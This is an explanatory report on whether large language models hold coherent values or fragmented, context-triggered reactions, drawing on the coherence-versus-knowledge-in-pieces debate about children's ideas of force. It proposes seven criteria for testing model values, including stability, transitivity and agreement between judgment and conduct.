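# Are language model values coherent theories or fragmented, context-triggered intuitions?

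## The question and the background it needs

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, give moral judgments when asked. They also choose between outcomes and explain their choices. Researchers disagree about what produces these answers. Some think a model has a few connected values that it applies across many situations. Others think it has many separate reactions, each triggered by particular details of a situation.

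An invented example shows why this question is hard to settle. A shop assistant tells a customer that his order will arrive on Friday, knowing that it will not. A nurse tells a dying patient that his son will arrive on Friday, knowing that he will not. When a user asks about each case, a model condemns the shop assistant's lie and approves of the nurse's. The model could be applying one principle, that a lie is wrong when the truth would have let the hearer do something better. The customer could have bought elsewhere, while the patient, who will not live until Friday, could only have grieved. But a model with no view about lying at all would give the same answers if it associated the word "customer" with fraud and refunds, and the word "dying" with comfort and mercy.

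More cases would help distinguish a principle from a reaction to a word. In one, the patient has another month to live and a telephone by the bed, and would have rung his son had he known. The nurse is now wrong under the principle, but a reaction to "dying" would still excuse her. In another, the assistant falsely tells the customer that she likes his coat. Nothing depends on this lie, so the principle allows it, but a reaction to "customer" would not. Either explanation could still be adjusted to fit the results, since a principle can acquire exceptions and a trigger can be subtler than a single word.

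On the coherence account, a model's judgments come from a few connected commitments that apply across many situations. On the fragmentation account, they come from many loosely connected tendencies, each triggered by particular features of a situation. The contrast comes from research on science education, where researchers disagreed about which account fit students' explanations of how objects move.

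The difference matters because nobody can test a model on everything users will ask, so anyone predicting its behaviour must rely on a sample of its answers. Suppose a company puts a thousand moral questions to a model and finds every answer acceptable. If the model's values are coherent, those answers are evidence of a handful of commitments that will also govern its answers to new questions. If its values are fragmented, each answer is evidence about cases that share its triggering features, and the whole set is almost no evidence about a case with a new combination of features. Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) argue in *Incoherent Values?* that nobody can rely on an agent if one of its choices gives no indication of what it will choose in a related situation. They think coherent values are probably a precondition for trusting autonomous systems outside the conditions of their training.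 They also rightly distinguish coherence from decency, since a model could apply a vile principle consistently.

Developers care about this too. Anthropic uses a long document about Claude's intended character, *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), to help train its Claude models. The document says that Claude's values should stay "fundamentally stable" whether the task is fiction, philosophy or technical work, but concedes that the model's behaviour may fall short of this aim. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) gives some reason to expect that it will fall short. Models' preferences shifted enough across deployment settings that the paper describes them as a "context-indexed family of stances".

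### How a language model produces an answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words or punctuation marks. The text it receives, called the prompt, includes the user's question and often instructions that the user never sees, such as a company's directions on how its assistant should behave. The model uses all of this text to compute a score for every token in a fixed vocabulary, which typically contains tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. A formula turns the scores into probabilities, and a program selects one token and adds it to the text. The model then repeats the computation on the longer text. A paragraph of moral advice takes a few hundred of these rounds.

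Chance comes in when the program selects a token. It can either take the most probable token every time or sample, which means drawing a token at random according to the probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how much the scores affect the draw. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) gives a toy example of a customer-service model with four possible next steps, scored 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. With these same scores, the probability of the best-scoring step is 0.87 at temperature 0.5, 0.64 at temperature 1 and 0.45 at temperature 2.

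Much of the research on model values uses a forced choice, a test in which the model must pick one of two options. If the answer is a single token, A or B, and these are the only candidates, the formula takes a simple form. With scores a and b and temperature T,

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b)/T)).

At a given temperature, the probabilities depend only on the difference between the scores. A difference of 1 gives A a probability of 73% at temperature 1, 88% at temperature 0.5 and 62% at temperature 2. As the temperature approaches zero, the model chooses the higher-scoring option almost every time, however small the difference. At temperature zero, a model that favours A by 51 to 49 and a model that favours it by 99 to 1 both answer A repeatedly. Ajayi and colleagues ran their forced choices at temperature zero, so agreement across their repeated trials is weak evidence of a strong preference.

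Scoring possible next words is compatible with both coherent and fragmented values. The model computes these scores from the whole preceding text through many layers. Those layers could contain something that functions as a principle about lying, or they could contain many associations with words like "customer" and "dying". Either would produce a score for "wrong" and a score for "acceptable".

Many current models also have a reasoning mode, in which the model generates a chain of thought, intermediate text that works through the question, before it answers. The model computes its answer partly from this text, so a general consideration written there can affect the verdict. A word sampled at random early in the chain of thought also has more opportunity to change the verdict. Testers can often run the same model with reasoning on and off, and a result for one setting may not hold for the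 other.

The scores come from training, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) divides into two main stages. In pretraining, developers feed a network billions or trillions of examples, many of them text from across the internet, and an algorithm adjusts the strengths of the network's internal connections, its weights, whenever its output is wrong. A language model learns to predict the next token, and the result is a base model, which can continue almost any kind of text. This stage doesn't require a single moral outlook. The text includes sermons, court rulings, sales manuals and forum quarrels, and to predict well the model has to match whichever kind it is continuing.

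Post-training then turns the base model into an assistant. It includes fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller, more specific set of examples, and reinforcement learning, in which the developer rewards some outputs and penalises others. The rewards may depend on human ratings or, for mathematics and programming, on an automatic check of whether the answer is correct. Developers exert most of their deliberate influence on a model's values at this stage.

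The dispute is partly about how far that influence spreads. Askell and colleagues report that training Claude on even quite narrow behaviour often has broad effects. Their example is a rule to always recommend professional help when a conversation turns to emotional topics, even when this does the person no good. They worry that a model trained on this rule would learn that it is the sort of entity that protects itself first. If the effects of training do spread in this way, some of a model's judgments must be connected, but this doesn't establish how many connections there are or whether they amount to a connected set of values.

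### What "value" and "preference" mean here

In this report, a preference is a disposition to choose one thing over another, and a value is a disposition to judge or choose in favour of some kind of thing, such as honesty or the relief of pain. Saying that a model has either one describes what it does, or would do, under stated conditions. Models may feel and want nothing, and so may lack values in a fuller sense, but that would not affect the question of whether these dispositions are coherent or fragmented.

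This usage has precedent in dispositionalism, which *AI Wellbeing* (2025) describes as the view in philosophy of mind that to believe or desire something is just to have suitable dispositions across actual and possible circumstances. Wide versions of the view include dispositions to have conscious experiences. Narrow versions, which Robert Stalnaker and Ruth Barcan Marcus have defended, leave these out, so on a narrow version a system could have desires without feeling anything. One can use the vocabulary without accepting dispositionalism. In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers speaks of "quasi-beliefs" and "quasi-desires". A system has a quasi-desire if its behaviour can sensibly be interpreted as that of something with the desire, which leaves open whether the desire is real.

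Whether models have feelings is a separate question. *Do bots feel bad?* (2026) grants that models show robust and systematic dispositions in forced choices, but denies that this establishes that they have pleasant or unpleasant states. A person with an addiction, for example, can want something badly, knowingly get it, and feel little or no pleasure. Some researchers study model preferences because they bear on welfare, but *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (2025) notes that readers who doubt that models have any welfare can still treat its results as measurements of behavioural tendencies. The evidence on coherence can be read the same way.

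The word "disposition" in this modest definition can suggest something broad and lasting, which would assume much of what the coherence account needs to show. So a disposition here can be as narrow as one likes. A tendency to condemn lies when the word "customer" appears counts as a value. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026), the philosopher Himmelreich tests several OpenAI models on moral dilemmas and treats the existence of a stable disposition behind a model's answers as a hypothesis. He also describes a rival reading, in which models merely construct answers in context and have no underlying disposition, and says that his data cannot decide between the two.

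### Why one answer shows little

Himmelreich's own results show why a single reply can mislead. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, about the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. The prompt named the problem, asked "Should I pull the lever?" and demanded a yes or no. Over 1,000 requests, the model answered yes 30% of the time. Someone who asked only once would have received a yes, a no or a refusal, and wouldn't have known that the other replies were common.

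Nine days later, Himmelreich sent the same prompt to the same version of the model, and the share of yes answers was 14%. He suspects the company had changed its safety filters or other software around the model, which would leave the weights as they were. Changing the wording had a much larger effect. GPT-4o answered yes in 99 to 100% of trials when he described the scenario in full or asked whether pulling the lever was morally permissible. Most of its replies to the original wording had been refusals or evasions, so the low figure showed that the model often would not answer a request for advice in that form, not that it thought pulling the lever was wrong.

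GPT-4o is an extreme case, and many models usually give the same answer when asked the same question again. *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026) asked 19 model configurations questions about health care, ten times per condition, with answers on five-point and seven-point scales. The median share of trials in which a model gave its most common answer ranged from 63% to 84%, depending on the question. Random answering would give 20% on a five-point scale and 14% on a seven-point scale. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) compares answers to identical moral prompts days or weeks apart. Two Claude models gave the same answer 97.5% and 98.8% of the time, and a third model, Luna, did so 85.6% of the time.

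*The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) measured how often a model's verdict flips by chance alone. It asked four models for repeated verdicts on 2,939 everyday conflicts before changing anything in the stories. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet hardly varied, while DeepSeek V3 gave identical verdicts in only 86.6% of the scenarios. Small changes to the story tended to tip a model's verdict in the same cases where it varied from run to run. Without the repeated runs, an experimenter who altered a detail and saw a different answer could not tell whether the detail had caused the change.

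Steadiness of this kind does not establish coherence, because a reaction triggered by the word "dying" could also occur every time. Repeating a prompt measures the strength of a model's preference on that prompt, but the two accounts disagree about how its preferences on different prompts fit together. Comparing those preferences still requires measuring each one first.

Researchers can ask a model the same question many times without earlier answers affecting later ones, which they could never do with students. A student remembers being asked before. She may repeat her answer to seem consistent, change it because she assumes the repetition means she was wrong, or have thought more about the question since. A model's weights do not ordinarily change while people use it, so each new session with no stored memory starts from the same state. Ajayi and colleagues could therefore present each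 pair of options to a model twenty times, ten times in each order, to detect any habit of picking whichever option came first.

The fresh start depends on how the tester sets up the experiment. Within a single conversation, the model computes each answer from text that includes its earlier answers, which makes it closer to the student. *Do large language models resemble humans in language use?* (2023) used both arrangements. Vicuna got a new session for every trial, while ChatGPT got many trials in each session, as a human participant would, because sessions were sometimes hard to obtain at the time. Products that store memories of past conversations also undo the fresh start, and changes to the software around a model can too, as Himmelreich found. A thousand answers from one model are not equivalent to answers from a thousand participants. They measure that model's leaning on one prompt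 quite precisely, but other models and prompts must be measured separately.

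## The dispute over students' ideas of force

From the mid-1970s, researchers found that students could take physics for years and still give wrong answers to simple questions about moving objects. Many students gave the same wrong answers, which suggested they had their own ideas about motion and weren't just guessing.

A standard example is a ball thrown straight up. Once it leaves the hand, gravity is the only force on it, air resistance aside. Gravity slows the ball until it stops, then speeds it up on the way down. In *A History of Conceptual Change Research*, diSessa (2014) reports that many novices instead think the hand gives the ball an upward force, which overcomes gravity at first. They say this force fades as the ball climbs, balances gravity at the top, and then becomes too weak to hold the ball up.

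The mistake is common even among engineering students. *The Changing Meanings of Force* (Ioannides and Vosniadou, 2002) describes an experiment in which Clement asked 34 first-year engineering students to draw the forces on a coin thrown upwards. Only 12% answered correctly, and 90% of the others drew an upward force as well as gravity. In two other groups, tested at the end of a mechanics course, 28% and 30% answered correctly.

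### Three explanations of untaught physics

In 1983 the psychologist Michael McCloskey argued that students who make this mistake hold a naive theory, meaning a small, consistent set of untaught beliefs that they use to explain and predict a whole domain. In the impetus theory he attributed to them, setting an object in motion gives it an internal force, or impetus, which keeps it moving. The impetus gradually runs out, either by itself or because of something outside the object, and the object slows down and stops. These beliefs would explain both the thrown ball and a book that slides along a table and comes to rest. John Buridan taught a very similar theory in the fourteenth century.

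If students reason from such a theory, they should make matching predictions wherever impetus would work in the same way. Michael Ranney compared a weight that comes loose from a swinging pendulum with a trapeze artist who lets go in mid-swing. *Coherence versus fragmentation in the development of the concept of force* (diSessa, Gillespie and Esterly, 2004) reports that only 20% of Ranney's subjects predicted matching paths. Even when subjects said the two situations were fundamentally similar, only 31% of their drawings matched. Anderson and colleagues got a more mixed result, in which students' predictions varied with the situation but their explanations stayed fairly consistent.

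Stella Vosniadou, a cognitive scientist in Athens, defends a looser kind of coherence. She thinks young children organise their experience into a framework theory, a set of very general assumptions about what kinds of things exist and why they behave as they do. Children assume, for example, that unsupported objects fall down, and that motion needs a cause while rest does not. They are not aware of holding these assumptions and do not test them as a scientist would. The assumptions allow many explanations of an event but make others hard to accept.

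Vosniadou and Skopeliti (2013), in *Conceptual Change from the Framework Theory Side of the Fence*, illustrate this with children's ideas of the Earth. A small child thinks the Earth is an ordinary solid object, flat and resting on something, with the sky above it. When a teacher says that the Earth is round, the child has to reconcile this with the beliefs that people stand on flat ground and things fall down. Some children conclude that the Earth is a hollow ball and that people live on flat ground inside it. Vosniadou calls such an idea synthetic because the child has combined a scientific fact with a conflicting older belief in a way that still makes sense to the child.

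Andrea diSessa, an education researcher at Berkeley, thinks both theories credit students with too much order. In his view, known as knowledge in pieces, intuitive physics consists largely of hundreds or thousands of small elements that become active in specific contexts. He calls these elements phenomenological primitives, or p-prims. They are phenomenological because people seem to see them directly in events, and primitive because people feel no need to explain them. One of them, Ohm's p-prim, is the idea that more effort brings more result and more resistance brings less. It fits a person pushing a box across a floor, since the box goes faster if she pushes harder and slower if somebody fills it with books. She can use this p-prim without any view about what keeps the box moving after the push ends.

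diSessa and colleagues suggest that McCloskey's impetus theory is really about half a dozen p-prims that work together in a particular class of situations. A ball in flight might call up one p-prim about effort and another about opposing influences that balance. They would look like a theory to a researcher who kept asking about thrown balls. In other situations some of them would drop out, and the student's answers would no longer fit the theory. Both views therefore predict the wrong answer about the ball, and a researcher who wants to choose between them has to ask about something else.

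### The Greek study

Ioannides and Vosniadou asked about a wider range of situations. They interviewed 105 children aged 4 to 15 at a school in Thessaloniki, for 20 to 25 minutes each, using 27 drawings. The drawings showed stones and balloons that lay on the ground, stood on a hill, fell, flew from a man's hand or stayed still while he pushed them. For 20 of the drawings, the interviewer asked whether there was a force on the object, and why. The other seven asked the children to compare objects, such as a thrown stone and one on the ground. The balloons helped separate size from weight, since a big balloon can weigh less than a small stone.

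The researchers identified four core meanings of "force" in the answers. In the internal meaning, an object has force because it is big or heavy. Kiriaki, a kindergartner, said there was a force on a big stone "because it is heavy and the children cannot hold it". In the acquired meaning, which resembles impetus, an object gains force when something sets it in motion and loses it when it stops. In the push/pull meaning, there is a force only while somebody pushes or pulls. In the gravity meaning, force is the Earth's attraction.

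Ioannides and Vosniadou then worked out how a child who always used one meaning would answer each group of questions, and looked for children whose answers fitted that pattern. Three of the situations show how the meanings come apart:

| Meaning | Stone at rest on the ground | Stone that a man pushes but cannot move | Thrown stone compared with a stone on the ground |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internal | Force, because it is heavy | Force that depends on the stone's size | Same force on both |
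| Acquired | No force | No force | Force on the thrown stone only |
| Push/pull | No force | Force from the man | No force on either |
| Gravity | Force of gravity | Force of gravity | Force of gravity on both |

Only 30 of the 105 children used a single core meaning throughout. Eleven used the internal meaning, 18 the acquired meaning and one the push/pull meaning, while nobody used gravity alone. The researchers classified another 63 children by allowing variants and combinations of these meanings. The largest group, 24 children, thought that heavy objects have a force at rest and acquire an additional one when they move. Another 20 mentioned gravity along with other forces, and 15 combined the acquired and push/pull meanings. Four thought that objects have an internal force, but less of it when they move. In total, the researchers counted 93 children, or 88.6%, as consistent and classed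 the other 12 as mixed.

Some of these categories were lenient. Anna and Michael, both fourth graders, compared a stone balanced precariously on a hilltop with a stable one. Anna said there was no force on the precarious stone because it was not stable. Michael said there was more force on it because it might fall. Both were counted among the 24 who combined the internal and acquired meanings.

Ioannides and Vosniadou defend the combinations by arguing that a child can use each part consistently in its own kind of situation. A ninth grader who sees a force in every push and in every moving stone gives predictable answers. But they also argue that the internal and acquired meanings contradict each other, because an object with an internal force should have resisted being moved, and so could not be moving with an acquired force as well. They suggest that children eventually notice this and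 give up the combination. diSessa and colleagues object that a combination of contradictory beliefs doesn't belong on a list of coherent meanings. If the 24 children with this combination were not counted as consistent, the consistent share would fall from 88.6% to 66%.

diSessa and colleagues doubt that the contradiction is real, since in physics inertia both resists the start of motion and keeps a moving object going. If they are right, the 24 children can stay. In that case 88.6% is a fair measure of how steadily the children applied their ideas to particular kinds of situation. It still leaves open how those ideas relate to one another, a matter that diSessa and colleagues call relational structure and on which they say such questions give almost no evidence.

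The pattern across ages may be the strongest evidence for coherence. Seven of the 15 kindergartners used the internal meaning. By sixth grade the acquired meaning was the most common, with 11 of 30 children, and 16 of the 30 ninth graders spoke of gravity and other forces. If each child had picked up unrelated ideas in a different order, the age groups would probably not have differed so neatly.

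### An attempt to repeat the result

diSessa and colleagues repeated most of the study in the United States and expected very similar results. They interviewed 30 subjects: nine preschoolers, nine elementary school pupils, six middle school pupils and six high school students. None of the high school students had taken a physics class, and none of the younger subjects remembered any lessons about force. The researchers condensed the Greek questions into ten sets. Each set showed two situations from the original study, asked whether there was a force in each, and then asked for a comparison. They left out the balloons, and in alternate sets they asked about a "push or pull" instead of a force.

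They also scored the answers differently. They ignored the children's justifications, which they found vague and hard to interpret, and recorded only whether the child saw a force, where it came from and which force was larger. This should have made it easier for a child's answers to match a meaning. For each child, they counted how many of the ten sets did not fit each of the seven meanings, then assigned the child to the meaning with the fewest mismatches.

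Only 5 of the 30 students matched a meaning on all ten sets. The researchers then allowed two misses in ten and excluded the preschoolers, whose answers they distrusted. Of the remaining 21 students, only 10 matched a meaning, and 9 of those were in the category for gravity and other forces, as all five full matches had been. The researchers thought this category was too vague to reveal much about how a student thinks, because under their scoring a student could match it by mentioning gravity every time.

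The gap between the two studies surprised them, so they rechecked their coding and tested whether their changes to the questions had caused it. When they asked about one stone in both wordings, only 2 of the 21 older subjects answered differently for "force" and "push or pull". Leaving out the extra comparison questions also changed almost nothing. They then considered whether the subjects shared a few meanings that nobody had thought of, in which case many subjects should have matched one another. By their calculation, 30 people with seven meanings between them would produce at least 55 matches, but they found only 11. Random answers would have produced about 0.02, so the subjects were not guessing.

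Another check compared answers to a question that the interviewers had asked twice in identical words. Four of the 21 older subjects changed their answer. The researchers could not tell whether the changes were mistakes or responses to something they had missed in the interview.

Mistakes of this kind could account for much of the low match rate. Suppose every subject firmly held one of the seven meanings but got one answer in ten wrong at random. Two askings of a yes-or-no question would then disagree 18% of the time, which is close to 4 in 21. Each set has three answers, so about 27% of sets would contain a mistake. If every mistake counted as a miss, only 46% of these coherent subjects would stay within two misses in ten, close to the actual 10 of 21, or 48%.

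This calculation is crude, because it relies on four changed answers and the lenient scoring would have forgiven some mistakes. Still, it suggests that the low match rate alone is weak evidence of fragmentation. It also makes the Greek result more puzzling, because children who made mistakes this often would rarely have matched a meaning on every question.

### New questions for the same subjects

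diSessa and colleagues found better evidence for fragmentation by asking the same subjects more questions about real objects. They chose situations that differed in ways the Greek meanings did not cover. A shared reaction to some feature of a situation could push most of the subjects' answers in one direction, which random mistakes would not do.

One pair of questions compared a ball whirling on a string with a ball running inside a circular tube. The two cases are alike under Newton's laws. They are also alike in weight, motion, stability and every other feature that defines the Greek meanings, so a subject who relied on one of those meanings had no reason to distinguish them. Yet 12 of the 18 older subjects who answered said the forces were different. The researchers had expected the string to suggest an active pull and the tube to suggest only guidance. Consistent with this, all six subjects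 who said which force was greater chose the string.

The subjects in the category for gravity and other forces also disagreed on this question. Of the eight who answered it, three said the forces were equal, three said the string's was greater, and two said the forces were different but would not rank them. Knowing that a subject belonged to this category therefore barely helped to predict the answer.

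Another pair of questions asked about a big block leaning on a small one and the small block leaning on the big one. The blocks push on each other equally hard in both cases. A subject who judged force by size would give the same answer about the big block each time. But 13 of the 19 older subjects who responded changed their answer depending on which block was leaning, as did 7 of the 8 from the gravity category. Most of the changes fit the researchers' prediction that the leaning block would seem to push harder, although two subjects said the reverse. When the researchers also distinguished a small force from no force, the eight subjects from the gravity category gave seven different patterns of answers.

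A defender of the Greek study could reply that the gravity category was never meant to cover strings and leaning blocks. The category includes unspecified "other forces". This reply saves the category, but we could then infer very little from it about situations outside the original questions. A fairer complaint is that the test involved just eight people and the vaguest of the seven meanings. The other categories had too few subjects to show whether the acquired meaning, for instance, would have divided in the same way.

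The researchers also asked about a ringing bell. Eleven of the 20 older subjects said there was a force in or around it, and most of those identified the force as vibration. One middle school pupil described "a force radiating from the bell". None of the four core meanings allows for a force that travels outwards by itself. The gravity category split again, with five subjects seeing a force and four seeing none.

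Oddly, high school students did worse than preschoolers at predicting how a yo-yo would move. Every subject, including the preschoolers, had said that a block moves in the direction of a push. But when the researchers asked which way a yo-yo would go if someone gently pulled its string, all six high school students and three of the eight preschoolers said that it would roll away from the pull. It actually rolls towards the pull. diSessa and colleagues think that older students have more experience of spinning things, so they expect a force on a round object to make it spin. If so, the students had learned a new reaction to a new kind of situation without changing their old one about blocks.

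### How the coherence side replies

Some of the disagreement may come from the Greek word for force, *dynamis*, which also means strength and power. A Greek child who says there is a force in a heavy stone may mean that the stone is strong, which would explain why the internal meaning was so common among the youngest children. Ioannides and Vosniadou proposed comparing Greek and English speakers to test this. diSessa and colleagues called language perhaps the most intriguing explanation for the studies' differing results, though they had no evidence for it.

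Ioannides and Vosniadou also scored each group of answers as a whole. diSessa and colleagues suspected that this might have forced the answers into a pattern, although they doubted that the effect was large. Vosniadou and Skopeliti attribute the disagreement partly to differences in method and partly to the material. They see a continuum between synthetic and fragmented ideas, with clear cases at the ends and harder ones in the middle, so two careful researchers could count the same children differently.

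Vosniadou and Skopeliti's more ambitious reply is that teaching produces much of the fragmentation. A framework theory allows some variety from the start. A child may say that night comes because the Sun goes behind the mountains, or because clouds cover it, and both explanations assume a fixed Earth with the Sun moving above it. School then teaches facts that don't fit this framework, and a child who adds "the Earth turns" to a story about the Sun going behind the mountains has two explanations that don't belong together. They therefore expect inconsistency to appear mainly where new information conflicts with the older framework.

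To test this, they gave 79 third and fifth graders near Athens a short text about day and night. One version said that the Sun goes down behind the mountains, and the other said that the Earth turns. Before reading, nearly all the children had an everyday explanation of their own. Of those who then read that the Earth turns, all but one distorted what they had read. Peter, a third grader, wrote that when the Earth turns, the Sun moves and goes to another country.

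The experiment shows that a lesson can leave a child with ideas that don't fit together, but not that the child's earlier ideas formed a theory. Peter's first explanation, that the Sun goes behind the mountains and the Moon comes up, could be an isolated belief. The argument is also hard to apply to the American subjects, who reported no lessons about force. They had presumably learned something about it somewhere, since all six high school students saw gravity acting on every object.

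The Greek results don't fit the argument well. Ninth graders had received the most teaching, yet none of them were in the mixed category. Ioannides and Vosniadou answer that the combinations are a sign of fragmentation, because students had added gravity and push/pull to the older acquired meaning, "destroying its coherence". But 35 of the 93 children they counted as consistent held exactly these combinations. Both descriptions can be true only if "consistent" refers to how steadily a child applies an idea and "coherent" to how well the child's ideas fit together. The headline figure of 88.6% then supports the claim that children apply their ideas steadily, but doesn't show whether those ideas fit together.

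### Studies in other countries

Douglas Clark, Gökhan Özdemir and others tried to find out why the two studies differed. *Exploring Sources of Variation in Studies of Knowledge Structure Coherence* (Clark, Menekse and colleagues, 2013) reviews this series of studies. In 2009, Özdemir and Clark gave the ten question sets to students in Turkey and scored the answers by both methods. The Turkish students were less consistent than the Greek children and more consistent than the Americans, but closer to the Americans. Scoring method did not appear to explain the gap between the original studies.

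In 2011 Clark and colleagues extended the comparison to Mexico, China, the Philippines, the United States and a second Turkish city. Students' consistency and their most common meanings of force both differed between countries, and scoring again did not seem to explain differences as large as those between the first two studies. Students also differed between American schools, although nearly all of them spoke English as their native language. Clark and colleagues therefore concluded that language was probably not the main cause.

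They next considered whether schooling caused the differences. American schools vary widely in what they teach, even within one city, while Turkey sets its curriculum, textbooks and teacher training nationally. If schooling were the cause, students in two Turkish cities should have similar ideas of force. They compared 78 students from the two cities in the earlier studies. The cities ranked 6th and 52nd of 81 on the national university entrance examination. They found no significant difference between the cities in students' consistency or in the meanings they used. They did find differences by age and by high school students' specialist subject, so the sample was large enough to reveal some effects.

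This makes schooling a plausible cause but does not establish it. A sample of 78 spread over four age groups could miss a moderate difference between the cities. The two cities also share a language and much of their culture, as well as a curriculum. If schooling matters, the Greek and American researchers may both have described their own subjects fairly well.

The two sides have since moved closer together. Vosniadou and Skopeliti accept that children have small pieces of knowledge such as p-prims, but think language and culture help children organise them into larger structures early on. They also accept that students often make up explanations on the spot to suit the situation. For their part, diSessa and colleagues accept that some p-prims apply very widely. They also think children's ideas about the shape of the Earth could be more coherent than their ideas about force, which draw on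 far richer everyday experience. If so, the same child could have something like a theory in one domain and separate pieces of knowledge in another.

According to Clark and colleagues, researchers now disagree mainly about which pieces of knowledge most influence the others, and about how stable patterns of thought form and change. diSessa believes that opinion in education has shifted towards fragmentation, though he is not a neutral judge and admits that developmental psychologists largely ignore his view. He also says that nobody thinks children are completely unsystematic. He complains that researchers have argued about coherence for decades, but almost none have built a model of what it is.

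## What coherence and fragmentation mean for values

The question is difficult partly because "coherent" can mean several things. In their 2004 paper, diSessa and colleagues argued that "coherent" and "fragmented" are badly defined and are not simple opposites. They imagined a large body of knowledge whose ideas follow from one another, almost like theorems in geometry, and a small one whose few ideas merely resemble each other. The larger one has more pieces, but they hold together better, so which is more fragmented depends on how we define the word.

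Moral outlooks can differ in the same way. One hospital adviser might work from sixty rules that all follow from a patient's right to decide. Another might have three maxims (be kind, be fair, be loyal) and no view on how they relate. The adviser with sixty rules has more to remember but is probably easier to predict.

diSessa and colleagues therefore replaced the single question with narrower ones. One is about contextuality, the range of situations in which someone applies an idea or value, and how sharp and stable its limits are. Suppose a model objects to deception. It may still help a user bluff at poker, write an advertisement or plan a surprise party, and a tester would want to know where its objections begin. The limits may be fuzzy, so that the model helps with the party in one conversation and objects in the next.

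Two values can also apply to the same situation. Honesty and kindness, for example, both bear on what to tell a friend who sings badly. In physics, force and energy both apply to a falling stone, but a physicist gets the same prediction from either because the theory relates them. If nothing relates a model's honesty to its kindness, its advice may depend on which one the user's wording brings up.

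Relational structure is how the elements connect, for example by deduction or only by likeness. A model might condemn forging a signature because forgery is deception, and condemn deception because it takes away a person's choice. Or it might condemn forgery because it resembles other cases of fraud. The verdict is the same either way, but a change in the model's view of deception should change the verdict only if the model derived it from that view.

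diSessa and colleagues also ask about specification, or how much a researcher must say before claiming to have described an idea. For force, they want to know when a person thinks a force exists, roughly how large it is, what kind of thing it is, how several forces combine, and what follows from them. The Greek study of children's ideas of force dealt almost entirely with existence and size. To say that a model "values honesty" is just as thin. Two models could both refuse to lie, while only one of them would tell a user that a colleague was lying.

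diSessa and colleagues used these questions to build a prototype of fragmentation, which they call "crowded-irregular". Such a system has many elements with overlapping ranges and ad hoc limits, and it may also be unstable. These properties need not occur together, so evidence for one is not automatically evidence for the others. Loosely connected ideas may be the best possible response to a rich and complicated domain, so they don't intend the label as an insult.

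### Seven criteria

Applied to values, these distinctions suggest seven criteria. Each describes one way in which a model's judgments and choices could hang together.

| Criterion | What it requires | Example of a failure |
|---|---|---|
| Stability on repetition | The same question gets the same answer | Ten identical requests produce six approvals and four refusals |
| Indifference to irrelevant changes | Details without moral weight leave the verdict alone | The model favours whichever option comes first |
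| Transitivity | Whoever prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C | The model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A |
| Monotonicity | Improving an option in the respect that matters never makes the model choose it less often against the same rival | The model funds a clinic that treats 50 people, but not the same clinic when it treats 60 |
| Agreement between principle and case | Verdicts on cases follow the rules the model states | The model says all lies are wrong, then approves a false reference |
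| Agreement between judgment and conduct | The model acts as it says one should | The model condemns flattery, then flatters the user |
| Brevity of description | A short description predicts most of the model's judgments | Only a long list of special cases predicts them |

Stability and indifference to irrelevant changes test contextuality, since they show whether a value's limits stay fixed and depend on something that matters. Transitivity, monotonicity and agreement between principle and case test relational structure. How briefly the values can be described depends on how much specification they need. Judging and acting differ in what diSessa and colleagues call perspective, the way someone approaches a situation, much as predicting and explaining did for Anderson's students.

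A model can meet most of these criteria while ignoring everything that matters morally. For example, a model that always picks the option with the longer description gives the same answer every time, and its choices are transitive because lengths form a ranking. Its choices are also monotonic, because changing "saves 20 lives" to "saves 90 lives" doesn't change the length. One sentence describes all its behaviour. However, the model fails badly on irrelevant changes, since a few extra adjectives can reverse its choice.

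The opposite case is a model with a sensible rule and intransitive choices. Suppose it compares charities on three considerations and picks whichever charity wins on at least two of them. Higher scores are better:

| Charity | People helped | Severity of their need | Certainty of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| School | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| Well | 1 | 3 | 2 |

The clinic beats the school on people helped and severity. The school beats the well on people helped and certainty, and the well beats the clinic on severity and certainty. These choices form a cycle, so no ranking of the three charities can reproduce them. Yet the model applies the same short rule every time and could state it accurately if asked. The cycle counts against a single ranking of outcomes, but it doesn't show that the model's choices come from many separate triggers.

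Transitive choices can also occur by luck. Suppose a model has no preferences, but flips a coin once for each pair of options and always repeats the result. Three options make three pairs and eight possible sets of results, only two of which are cycles, so the model will look transitive 75% of the time. With five options, the chance falls to 120 in 1,024, or about 12%. A transitivity test is hard to pass by luck only when it compares many options.

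People's judgments about particular cases often don't match the principles they state. *Scattered naive theories* (Leiser, 2001) describes a study in which young adults named men and women they knew and judged which of them would make stable couples. They answered confidently but struggled to explain their answers. When asked what a matchmaker should look for, almost all of them first said that partners should resemble each other. They took this rule back after finding that it rarely fitted couples they knew, so it wasn't what had produced their confident judgments. Many concluded that love was a kind of "chemistry".

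An agent's judgments can differ from its conduct even when it is being honest. In *Fragmented Models of Belief*, Egan borrows the philosopher Robert Stalnaker's example of a chess player who plays expertly but gives terrible advice. The player can play his own game well while sincerely giving his classmates bad advice about theirs. A model could likewise give careless advice about privacy while handling a user's own data with care. Each behaviour might be consistent on its own, so a test of only one would miss the mismatch.

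Brevity is the hardest criterion to apply fairly, because the length of a description depends on the words available. "The model objects to unkindness" is short, but nobody can use it to predict the model's answers without knowing which acts count as unkind. If the model calls a blunt refusal unkind in one case and honest in the next, the short description leaves out a long list of special cases. In a fair test, people would use the description to predict the model's answers before seeing them.

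### Noise, context and separate maps

Fragmentation and random noise both make answers vary, but fragmented answers can be predictable. diSessa and colleagues reject the idea that knowledge in pieces is a jumble. They think individual p-prims are stable and that the same situation tends to call up the same ones. Suppose a model approves half of a hundred proposed dismissals. If it answers at random, it will approve any one case about half the time when asked repeatedly. If it reacts to whether the employee has children, it might approve every dismissal of a childless employee and reject all the others. A tester could predict the model's next answer only in the second case.

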